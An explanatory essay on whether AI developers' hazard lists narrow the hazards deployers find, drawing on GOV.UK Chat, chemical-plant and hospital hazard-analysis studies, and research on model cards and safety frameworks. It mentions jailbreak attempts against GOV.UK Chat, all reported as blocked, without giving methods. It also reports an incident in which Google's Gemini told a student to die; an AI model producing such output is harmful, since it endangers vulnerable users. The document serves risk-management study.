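# Do hazard lists supplied by AI developers narrow what deployers look for?

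## What does a developer hand over, and what would narrowing mean?

Many organisations that offer AI services don't train their own model. They pay a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and build a product around it. The company also gives them documents that describe what can go wrong. A hospital or council that reads these documents may learn of dangers its own staff would never have thought of, but its staff may also stop looking for dangers the documents leave out. How much a developer's list helps depends on the balance between these two effects.

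### A government chatbot

In May 2026 the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the government's phone app that answers questions about topics such as tax, benefits and driving. The launch announcement, GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), reports that 7,800 people asked it more than 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March. GDS runs the chatbot on Claude, a family of models from Anthropic. Anthropic is the developer ("provider" in EU law), the organisation that builds the model, and GDS is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own service.

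*DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record GDS published in October 2025, describes how the system answers a question. Software first rejects any question in which it finds personal data, such as phone or card numbers. It then searches a database of roughly 100,000 government web pages for passages close in meaning to the question. Claude writes an answer from those passages, a language model is used again to check the answer's tone and content, and the user sees the result with links to the source pages. Anthropic trained one component of this system, Claude, and GDS chose or built the rest.

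Other public services have similar arrangements. Auckland Council's *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request* (2026) describes an assistant, also built on large language models, that residents use to report graffiti, missed bins and roaming dogs. Broderick (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* on tools for hospitals and other healthcare organisations.

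GDS names two risks in its record, jailbreaking (where a user tricks the chatbot into output outside its intended use) and inaccurate answers. Both are standard topics in AI developers' own documents, but this short list is poor evidence that GDS looked only where Anthropic had pointed. The record is a public summary written for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, and GDS had separately completed a data protection assessment, a security assessment and an IT health check.

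GDS learned of further problems by watching people use the service. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two pilots with more than 10,000 users. Those users made 508 jailbreak attempts, and the safeguards stopped all of them. But some people got no answer because of how they phrased their questions, and some wanted an adviser who could see their personal file, which the chatbot could not offer. Inaccurate answers often dealt with only part of the question. In a comment under the post, a reader asked about aid for their children, and GDS staff had to remove personal details from it. Problems like these depend on who is asking, what they are asking about, and what else the service provides, so Anthropic, writing for all its customers at once, could hardly have listed them in this form.

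### Hazards, risks and ways of searching

A hazard is a source or situation that can lead to harm, and harm is damage to people or to the things they own and depend on. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws much the same distinction, based on international safety standards. In GOV.UK Chat, an outdated page in the database is a hazard. The harm occurs when somebody reads it and fails to claim a benefit, and the risk depends on how often that happens and how much money is at stake. Developers and deployers often also call hazards "risks", as GDS does in its record.

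A hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards, with their causes, consequences and safeguards. In one established method, the hazard and operability study, analysts go through a system part by part and consider how each could deviate from what its designers intended. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the analysts work through words such as "no", "more" and "less". These guide words prompt people to think of deviations without naming any hazard. Applied to a chatbot's answer, "less" might lead a team to consider a reply that covers only half the question, and "late" a reply based on an out-of-date rule.

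A checklist, by contrast, is a fixed set of specific items to check one by one, such as whether the software rejects card numbers. A template is a document with set headings or ready-made text to complete. GDS wrote its record on a template that the UK government maintains through its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. That template has a heading for risks and mitigations, from which the writer can see that some risks belong there but not which ones. A template with blank fields therefore steers its user less than a checklist does, though one with ready-made text can steer the user just as much.

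### The documents that carry a hazard list

A hazard list is the written set of hazards a developer hands over, in whatever documents it appears. Anthropic spreads its list over several documents, partly to meet legal duties. It publishes a system card with each new model, covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. Its Usage Policy sets out prohibited uses and the conditions for high-risk uses. Its risk reports assess the overall risk from all its models.

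Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It has chapters on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the safety of agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer). Smaller headings include political bias, self-harm and factual errors. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the next version's card under much the same headings. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Meta also publish system cards, while Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" and Google relies on model cards, which are shorter descriptions of a single model.

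Sidhpurwala and colleagues consider the section on limitations and known biases perhaps the most actionable part of such documents, because an organisation that knows a weakness in advance can add a filter or have a person check the output. The documents vary in scope, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised by threat model, meaning the route by which a catastrophe might happen. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, points out that the report's focus on catastrophic risks leaves out misleading information that a model makes up, which is one of the two risks GDS named for GOV.UK Chat. The system card does include that risk, so what a deployer learns depends on which document it reads.

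Some hazards will be missing from all of them. Ziosi and colleagues note that many harms emerge only after a deployer has built a model into an application and put it into wide use. Others come from the deployer's own staff and routines, and the UK government offers *The Mitigating Hidden AI Risks Toolkit* for such behavioural and organisational risks. Every deployment is therefore likely to have some real hazards that are on the developer's list (listed hazards) and others that are not (unlisted hazards).

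### The arithmetic of narrowing

Narrowing means that a deployer who reads a hazard list finds fewer unlisted hazards than they would have found without it. The definition doesn't depend on how many listed hazards they find or on the total, which makes it testable.

Suppose a deployment has L listed and M unlisted hazards. A deployer working without the list finds a share p of both kinds, or p(L + M) hazards. Now the same deployer reads the list first, adopts all of it, and then searches for more. It has all L listed hazards and finds a share r of the unlisted ones, which makes L + rM. The change in the total is

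L(1 − p) − M(p − r).

The first term is the gain from listed hazards that the deployer would have missed on its own. The second is the loss from unlisted hazards that it would have found on its own but now overlooks. Narrowing occurs when r is smaller than p. If r is larger, the list has widened the search, perhaps by freeing time or suggesting related problems.

In an invented example, there are 36 listed hazards and 24 unlisted ones. Deployers find 50% of hazards without the list, and 25% of the unlisted ones after reading it.

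| How the deployer works | Listed hazards found | Unlisted hazards found | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches without a list | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Reads the list, then searches | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Searches, then adds the list | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| Copies the list without searching | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Reading the list first raises the total from 30 to 42 but halves the number of unlisted hazards the deployer finds. Anyone who judged the list by the total would call it a success and miss this loss. A deployer that copies the list and does no searching still ends up with more entries than one that searches carefully without the list.

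Deployers get the best result by searching for hazards first and adding the developer's list afterwards. Safety analysts would recognise this as independent identification, a search made before, or without, seeing someone else's list. Deployers still learn of any listed hazards they missed, and the list doesn't narrow their own search, but they spend time finding hazards that were already on it.

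At these finding rates, reading the list first would lower the total only if unlisted hazards outnumbered listed ones by more than two to one. A more capable deployer could miss more hazards as a result of reading the list, because it finds more unaided. If a team finds 80% of hazards unaided and the list halves its rate for unlisted ones to 40%, its total on the same 60 hazards falls from 48 to about 46.

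In the model, listed and unlisted hazards are also equally easy to find, which probably overstates the list's benefit. Developers tend to list well-known problems, which a deployer is likely to think of anyway. Suppose the deployer in the table would have found 30 of the 36 listed hazards unaided instead of 18. The list then adds only 6, the narrowed search loses 6, and the total is 42 either way. A real deployer may also miss parts of a 200-page document, which would shrink the gain further.

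### Why severity can reverse the result

A count gives every hazard equal weight. In the table, a deployer who reads the list first finds 18 more listed hazards and 6 fewer unlisted ones than a deployer with no list. If the hazards lost carry on average more than three times the risk of those gained, reading the list leaves the deployer worse off, despite the higher total. For example, an outdated benefit deadline that a chatbot repeats to thousands of people could do more harm than many lapses of tone.

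It is hard to say in general whether listed or unlisted hazards matter more. Developers give much of their space to the most severe hazards they can imagine, such as help with biological weapons, so the listed hazards would matter far more if severity were the only measure. But a chatbot that answers only from government web pages offers little scope for that kind of misuse, so the risk in this deployment may be small. Developers have also often built safeguards against the hazards they list, while there may be none against an unlisted hazard that the deployer overlooks. The weight of each hazard depends on the particular deployment, so a study that reports only counts does not answer this part of the question.

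The two orders of work are easier to compare, because searching before reading the list yields the same listed hazards as reading it first, plus 6 more unlisted ones. No weighting of listed against unlisted hazards can therefore reverse the result. The result could change only if reading the list first led people to find fewer but more serious unlisted hazards.

### Testing for it, and three ways it could happen

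To test for narrowing directly, researchers would give two comparable groups the same deployment to analyse and show the developer's list to only one of them. They would then count the genuine hazards each group found that are not on the list. In the invented case, the group without the list would find 12 and the group with it 6. The comparison works without the true number of unlisted hazards, which nobody ever knows. Someone must still judge which suggestions are real hazards, preferably without knowing which group made them.

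A drop from 12 to 6 could happen because people think of less. A team that has just read several pages on jailbreaking and made-up facts may keep producing variations on those themes and never ask who is left without any answer. Psychologists have several possible explanations for this.

A long, professional list could also lead people to stop sooner, even when their ideas are as good as ever, because it makes the job look nearly finished. Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett, whose work on risk assessment Ziosi and colleagues cite, warn that a taxonomy of risks can give a misleading sense of completeness. Stopping early can produce the same count as finding hazards more slowly. If a team without the list finds 12 unlisted hazards in two days at a steady pace, a team with the list could find 6 by working at half that pace for two days or by stopping after one. An experiment has to record time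 as well as hazards to distinguish the two effects. The distinction affects the remedy, since better prompts help a team that has run out of ideas, while a fixed minimum search time helps one that quits early.

A list could also narrow the search if the organisation treats responding to it as the whole duty. A manager asks for a written response to every item the developer has named, and the project moves on once the team supplies it. The team might be able to name a dozen further hazards, but nobody has asked them to or paid for the hours. They then find almost no unlisted hazards, whether or not the list has affected how they think. Laboratory experiments are poorly suited to detecting this because the experimenter has already told every participant to search, so the evidence has to come from organisations at work.

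## How many hazards do expert analyses miss?

A deployer who searches less after reading a developer's hazard list is trusting that list to be nearly complete. Engineers and health researchers have tried to measure how complete expert hazard analyses are, mostly in chemical plants, hospitals and defence projects. Their figures for coverage, the share of all real hazards that an analysis finds, range from about a third to about 90%. Much of this variation comes from how each study defines "all real hazards". Most studies tested one of two methods, HAZOP or FMEA.

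### How a HAZOP works

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is the part-by-part search that uses guide words. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the method to 1963, when three people at the chemical company ICI met regularly for several months to examine the design of a new phenol plant.

In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) describe how they carried out the steps at a Danish plant that separated methanol from another product by boiling the mixture.

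1. The team numbers every "volume" on a drawing of the plant. A volume is a space that operators can close off and in which material or energy can build up, such as a tank, a pump or a length of pipe.
2. For each volume, the team works through possible deviations, such as temperature too high, level too low or a breach of the vessel wall. For pipes, the deviations include no flow and reverse flow.
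3. The team writes down what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it.
4. If this reveals a problem, the team changes the design or makes one person responsible for solving it later.
5. The team moves on to the next volume and starts again.

Asking about reverse flow, for instance, draws attention to methanol vapour blowing back into the feed tank. The Danish team added a U-shaped liquid trap to prevent this.

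A HAZOP should in principle cover all deviations, because the team applies every guide word to every part. But Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, note that a team can consider the right deviation and still miss a cause or consequence. They also surveyed ten offshore operating companies and found that a large majority had altered the standard method. Some companies made an entry for every guide word, while a small minority recorded only the problems that called for action. Anyone reading one of these shorter records would not learn of hazards that the team thought existing safeguards covered.

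### How an FMEA works

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and the ways each can fail, called failure modes. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. The method goes back to a US military procedure of 1949. Hospitals now also use it, analysing the steps in a patient's care instead of components. It is especially common in radiotherapy, where 48 of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used it.

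Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how hospitals use the method. A team from several professions picks a high-risk process and draws it as a flow chart. For each step, the team lists what could fail, why, and with what effect. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, so scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192. The team tackles the failures with the highest numbers first.

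Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores because the scores are only ranks. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product if severity is 3 and the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 if severity is 8 and the other scores are 3 and 8. An FMEA's ranking is therefore less reliable than its numbers make it look, even when the list of failures is good.

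Both methods depend on a drawing or flow chart, and analysts easily miss a hazard that doesn't correspond to anything on it. This limits how well the methods work for AI. GDS could draw the route from a user's question to GOV.UK Chat's answer, but engineers can't yet divide the language model in the middle into parts with known failure modes, the way they can divide a pump.

### What counts as all the hazards?

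Nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards to check an analysis against. In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) asks "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?", and says that analysts cannot answer these questions using HAZOP or FMEA. Researchers who want to estimate the percentage of hazards an analysis misses must therefore choose a substitute for the complete list.

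To estimate how many hazards an analysis missed, many studies compare it with a pooled list of everything that several teams or methods found. The list leaves out whatever they all missed, which makes coverage look too high. Other studies use accident or incident reports, which leave out hazards that haven't caused trouble yet. The choice of list can change the result. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) cites earlier experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP teams found 89% of the known hazards of the kind the method looks for. The figure was 71% when measured against accident reports.

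Taylor and colleagues define completeness in two ways, as the share of hazard sources that an analysis finds and as the share of the expected loss that comes from the sources it finds. An analysis that finds nine of ten hazards scores 90% on the first definition, but only 50% on the second if the missed hazard accounts for half of the expected loss. Published figures nearly always use the first definition.

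Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asked that analysts at least know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. A developer can't know every hazard, but it could include this information with its hazard list.

### Chemical plants, oil and construction

Taylor and colleagues identified about 200 significant hazard sources at the Danish distillation unit from drawings and procedures. Testing and starting up the finished plant revealed about 20 more that nobody could have seen on a drawing, including a drain that would have splashed the operator with hot water. On these numbers, the analyses of drawings and procedures found about 90% of the hazards.

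That 90% is the combined result of the team's HAZOP and three later steps: a study of operator errors, a search through a long checklist of accident causes, and the safety officer's own checks. It also assumes that no hazards remained after start-up. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately after start-up and called it interim, and any hazard found later would lower the figure. They were also assessing methods they had helped develop.

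A study of operator errors led to 23 changes in a plant, although a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) had already covered the same equipment. A major reason was that nobody had written the operating procedures when the HAZOP took place, so the team couldn't examine what would happen if an operator left a valve open from the previous step. AI developers are in a similar position when they analyse a model before its deployers have decided what staff and customers will do with it.

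The Danish project also offers some early evidence on lists. Using forms with common causes already printed on them, the team recorded 19 possible disturbances for the distillation unit, compared with 9 in an earlier analysis of similar equipment without the printed causes. The forms may have helped, but the team had also learned from the earlier analysis. But Taylor and colleagues noticed that their checklist for volumes tended to hide problems with heat exchangers. They had underestimated a blockage in the condenser, probably because solving a different blockage had drawn their attention away from it. These observations from a single project are not a test of narrowing, but they suggest that a list can widen the search for some hazards while narrowing it for others.

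The most favourable figures come from Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that sells HAZOPs and so has a commercial interest in the method's reputation. At several sites, it had two equivalent expert teams analyse the same unit. It reports that their findings overlapped by 80% and that each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios the other found. It does not report how many sites it used or how it matched the findings. It also attaches many conditions, including experienced leaders, accurate drawings and separate analyses of start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It reports that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited lack these separate analyses.

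The two percentages suggest that teams agree more on major accidents than on hazards in general, which would matter more than the count. But AIChE's list of common oversights includes rare catastrophic events, human error, and accidents that teams dismiss because two things would have to fail at once. Primatech, another firm that sells HAZOP services, warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones.

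A second team using the same method may miss the same hazards. *Comparing PHA Review Techniques* (2012), a case study from an AIChE congress, therefore compared real HAZOPs in the oil and gas industry with a "cold eyes" review, a fresh examination built around what-if questions. The two methods differed in how successfully they identified hazards. Such a comparison can expose gaps in a HAZOP, but it doesn't count hazards that both reviews missed.

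Fleming and England's *Anchor-based Goals and Personality Effects on Hazard Identification in Risk Assessment* cites construction research in which documented risk assessments identified 66–90% of hazards on average, depending on the type of project. It mentions this in passing, without explaining how the original researchers established the full set of hazards, so the range is weak support for any particular figure. In Fleming and England's own experiment, 72 students read descriptions of four workplaces and found on average 13.3 of 46 hazards, or 29%. The full set was a list written in advance, plus any other valid hazards the students named. Many deployers' staff will know their own service better than these students knew a garage or nightclub, but will have no more training in hazard analysis.

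The European ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, compared expert teams only with one another, so it didn't need a complete list of the true hazards. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams analysed the same ammonia store. The teams received the same documents and answers to questions, and agreed on common assumptions, but still used many different approaches to identify hazards. Teams that ranked accidents by probability agreed fairly well with one another, but their ranking could differ completely from that of teams that didn't use probabilities. The project doesn't show what share of hazards the teams missed, but it does show that experts with the same information can still disagree about which hazards deserve attention.

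### Hospital teams

Hospital studies are closer to an AI deployer's situation, because many of the hazards come from staff, software and the people they serve. In one English hospital trust, two teams carried out separate FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises Shebl, Franklin and Barber's comparison of the results. Each team listed about 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams did not agree on the five most important failures. One team made 26 recommendations and the other made 39, with 9 in common.

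An overlap percentage depends on whether it is a share of one team's list or of both lists combined. The 17 shared failures are 34% of either team's list, but 20% of the 83 different failures on the two lists together. Process Improvement Institute's 80% could have been calculated either way.

Shebl and colleagues later compared the two teams' combined results with three years of incident reports from the same trust. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. The other nine were of only two types. Seven were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. A consultant who read the finished analysis noticed that it also left out other things, such as checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight.

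An omitted dose may be easy to overlook because it is a failure in which nothing happens. GOV.UK Chat failed in a similar way when users got no answer because of how they phrased a question.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared an FMEA with a faster technique called SWIFT, in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each step, at a London service that monitors patients on the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Each method had five participants (three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer), none of whom had used such methods before. The FMEA took six hours, including lunch, and the SWIFT session took two.

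The FMEA group listed 72 hazards and the SWIFT group 61. Only 16 of the FMEA hazards had a full match on the SWIFT list, and another 14 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 hazards that it wanted to pursue. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including recording the wrong dose. So the lists differed even on hazards that the participants considered serious. The different methods and the difference in time may explain part of the disagreement.

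Potts and colleagues also had accident investigations, staff interviews and the minutes of the service's governance board. These pointed to poor communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries. One group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis. Both groups had worked from the same diagram, which covered only the steps under the service's control. Although they found different hazards in those steps, they missed many of the same hazards elsewhere.

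### Estimating what everyone missed

Two teams' lists can also give an estimate of how many hazards neither team found. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Biologists catch, tag and release some animals, then make a second catch. They use the share of tagged animals in the second catch to estimate the size of the whole population.

Suppose a system has N hazards. One team finds n1, another finds n2, and m hazards appear on both lists. If the teams work independently and all hazards are equally easy to find, the second team should find the same share of the first team's hazards as of all hazards:

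m / n1 ≈ n2 / N

Rearranging this gives the estimate:

N ≈ n1 · n2 / m

If there are 100 hazards and two independent teams each find 40, the second team should find 40% of the first team's 40, so they share 16. The estimated total is then 40 × 40 / 16 = 100, which is correct. Together the teams have found 40 + 40 − 16 = 64 different hazards and missed 36.

For the two antibiotic teams, the formula gives 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which each team found 34%. Potts and colleagues applied the statistician Chapman's version of the formula, which adjusts for small samples, to the warfarin service. Counting each partial match as half a match, they estimated that there were 190 hazards. By that estimate, the SWIFT group found 32% of the hazards and the FMEA group found 38%, while about 80 were found by neither group.

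These estimates depend heavily on what counts as the same hazard. In medical statistics, *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* states that the method requires both sources to define a case in exactly the same way and researchers to identify every match. Hazard analyses rarely meet these conditions, because one team may write "human error" where another writes "inadequate training" and "stressful working environment". Potts and colleagues' estimate would have been about 150 if they had counted partial matches as full matches, and about 260 if they had ignored partial matches.

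Caseley and colleagues, from a UK defence laboratory and a safety consultancy, used the method on two companies competing for a military equipment contract. Halfway through the assessment, the companies had listed 45 and 33 hazards for the basic design, with 22 in common. The estimated total was 67.5, so the companies had found about 67% and 49% of the hazards. At the end, they listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The estimated total fell to 47, of which each company had found 85–88%.

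Caseley and colleagues think the analyses had probably matured. But the companies had listed 56 different hazards by the halfway point, and the later estimate implies that only 47 exist. Some hazards may have disappeared as the designs developed. A different auditor made the second comparison and may have matched entries more generously. Both companies also used checklists alongside HAZOP. If those checklists shared items, the companies would have agreed more often without having searched better.

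### What a shared list does to the estimate

Capture-recapture fails when the two sources influence each other or draw on the same material. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* gives the example of death certificates and post-mortem results. The same cases tend to appear in both, so the overlap is large and the registry looks more complete than it is. Similarly, two teams that start from the same hazard list tend to find the same hazards, which makes their analyses look more complete than they are.

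Now suppose both teams receive a list of 20 of the same 100 hazards. Each team adopts the whole list and finds a quarter of the other 80, for a total of 40, as before. The teams now share the 20 listed hazards and 5 of the 20 unlisted ones that each found, for a total of 25. The estimate drops to 40 × 40 / 25 = 64.

| | Independent teams | Teams with a shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by each team | 40 | 40 |
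| Hazards on both lists | 16 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 64 |
| Different hazards found by the two teams together | 64 | 55 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 36 | 9 |
| Real number that both missed | 36 | 45 |

With the shared list, the teams together find 9 fewer hazards and miss 45, but the estimate is that they miss only 9. Each team appears to have found 62.5% of all hazards, when it still found 40%.

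The error always goes in this direction. With L listed hazards, M unlisted ones and a share r of the unlisted ones that each team finds, the estimate falls short of the true total by

LM(1 − r)² / (L + r²M).

The shortfall is zero only if there is no list, the list covers every hazard, or both teams find every unlisted hazard. It grows as r falls. If the list narrows the search so that each team finds only 10% of the unlisted hazards, real coverage drops to 28%, but apparent coverage rises to 74%. Teams that only copy the list agree perfectly and appear to have found everything. Similar hazard analyses from several deployers who read the same system card would therefore be poor evidence that they missed few hazards.

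High overlap doesn't prove that a list caused it. Suppose two independent teams each find 70% of 50 easy hazards and 10% of 50 hard ones. They again find 40 each and share 25, so the estimate is again 64. You can't tell from the numbers alone whether a list influenced the teams or some hazards are obvious to everyone. Teams with very different expertise may instead overlap too little, which makes the estimated total too high and the analysis look less complete than it is.

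If researchers know what was on the shared list, they can correct for its effect by comparing only the unlisted hazards each team found. In the example, each team found 20 unlisted hazards and the teams had 5 in common, which gives 20 × 20 / 5 = 80, the correct number of unlisted hazards. But when the overlap is this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the teams had happened to have 3 hazards in common, the estimate would have been 133, and with 7 it would have been 57.

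## How much do AI developers' own risk lists leave out?

Researchers who study AI developers' lists have mostly counted categories of hazard, such as discrimination or fraud, instead of individual hazards. One vague sentence can count as covering a category even if it misses nearly every hazard in it, so these counts measure coverage less well than the figures from chemical plants and hospitals.

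### Empty and copied risk sections

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies, researchers and hobbyists publish AI models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on a topic such as risks, limitations, bias or misuse.

Most of those sections contained no information. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the default template text, which asks for details of the risks, unchanged. Some others only referred readers to another card. That left 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, with any information in that section.

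Developers had also copied much of the remaining text. Rao and colleagues found that 96% of the 64,116 sections were exact duplicates and that only 2,672 cards had text of their own. Most of the duplicates were the untouched template, but these numbers imply that about 7,000 of the 9,668 cards with real content also repeated another card.

Copying a risk section can be reasonable, because many developers adapt an existing model to a new task and the new model probably keeps many of the old one's weaknesses. Rao and colleagues suspect that the habit of adapting models helps explain why the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. But a copied section leaves out any hazard that the adaptation introduced. Copied safety documents in other industries have the same problem.

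These figures are a poor guide to frontier developers. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so individuals and small teams almost certainly wrote most of the cards, although Rao and colleagues don't break the numbers down by size of developer. Omitting risks from a 200-page system card is also a different problem from leaving a form blank. The findings matter more to a deployer that downloads a free model, because it may get no hazard list. Its search then isn't narrowed by the developer's list, but it also has to identify hazards without the developer's help.

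### Comparing warnings with incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' warnings with two databases, the AI Risk Repository and the AI Incident Database. The repository, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks from academic and industry publications. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) sort its entries into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 narrower subdomains. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm involving AI and held 869 incidents in January 2025. Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort the warnings and incidents into the same seven domains. Its classifications matched those of human coders for 84% of a sample of 50 warnings.

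| Domain | Share of developers' warnings | Share of researchers' entries | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | over 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' other warnings concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). Those two domains accounted for 27% and 24% of incidents. The largest gap was in malicious use, much of it fraud and targeted manipulation. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

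Shares of warnings and shares of incidents measure different things, so the first row doesn't show that developers miss most malicious use. Suppose a card has nine warnings about bias and one about fraud. Fraud makes up only 10% of the warnings, but the reader still learns about it. If the developer deletes six of the bias warnings, fraud's share rises to 25%, but the reader learns nothing more about it.

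The incidents also come from every kind of AI, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray, whereas most models on Hugging Face are language models. And journalists are more likely to report a striking fraud than a slow change in working conditions. A better test would be to take models that criminals could use for fraud and count how many of their model cards mention that risk.

Even then, someone would have to decide what counts as mentioning a risk. Rao and colleagues quote a card whose only warning about a video model is that it "outputs realistic faces". A deployer would have to infer that someone could use those faces to impersonate a customer or colleague. The warnings in other cards amount to little more than that the model "makes mistakes".

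In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) studied 1,901 AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each incident, they checked whether the company that provided or used the AI system had disclosed that type of risk, as classified by MIT's 24 subdomains, before the incident or in its next filing. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed it at either point.

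Filings mentioned the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power. For example, in November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first type of harm but not the second.

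A company that discloses many types of risk will match some incidents by chance. To account for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures matched a risk the company had already disclosed, compared with 62% in the real data, so companies anticipated these failures only slightly better than chance. For social system harms, the figure was 29% after shuffling and 1% in the real data. The evidence that companies neglect social harms is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cover system failures well.

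The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type was 50% overall, but it fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Social system harms were the exception, with 96% still undisclosed since 2024.

All of this is weak evidence about hazard analyses, because companies write these filings for investors. US rules require them to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may have studied a hazard thoroughly and left it out because it would cost shareholders little. A single general sentence about AI can also count as disclosure of a hazard that nobody at the company has analysed. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

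Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 58% of incidents when they provided the AI system, but for only 24% when they just deployed it. Deployers may have thought less about AI hazards, or they may have relied on general warnings about defective products, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest. When companies hadn't disclosed the risk type before an incident, they did so afterwards in only 9% of cases.

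### What frontier developers commit to look for

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers from SaferAI scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

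The median score for risk identification was 16%. Scores ranged from 7% to 32%, and OpenAI scored highest. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best practice on each criterion would have scored 47%. Nine of the companies tracked two to four areas of risk. None scored above 10% for committing to a process, such as open-ended testing, that could reveal kinds of risk it didn't already track.

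A score of 16% means that a company's framework contains few of the commitments Stelling and colleagues looked for, not that the company misses 84% of hazards. They gave no credit for work described outside the framework, such as Anthropic's 2022 research on open-ended red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave without a fixed list of faults to test. A company could therefore search widely and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark. Some companies did better on finding new areas of risk after release, where Meta and Cohere each scored 50%.

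Few companies explained why they had left risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on this. Cohere did explain why it omitted nuclear and radiological risks and models that copy themselves, arguing that studies of how likely these dangers are lack mature methods and clear theories of how the harm would occur. A deployer could easily take such an omission to mean that the danger is small, when the developer means that the evidence is poor.

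Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, compared OpenAI's framework with MIT's 24 subdomains of AI risk. They found that OpenAI had prioritised evaluation in only three subdomains, planned some research in another three and left evaluation of the other 18 optional. Even the three priority subdomains had gaps. For example, one covers many kinds of weapons, but OpenAI's priorities didn't include autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

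The scope is narrow because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is for "frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To become a priority, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. A government chatbot giving an outdated benefit deadline clearly doesn't meet these criteria.

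As Coggins and colleagues acknowledge, OpenAI also tests for problems outside the framework. When it released o3 and o4-mini, it reported tests for made-up facts, bias and jailbreaks, among other things. The count of 3 out of 24 therefore describes the scope of one document. Some of the subdomains, such as weak regulation and competition between developers, aren't faults of a particular model anyway.

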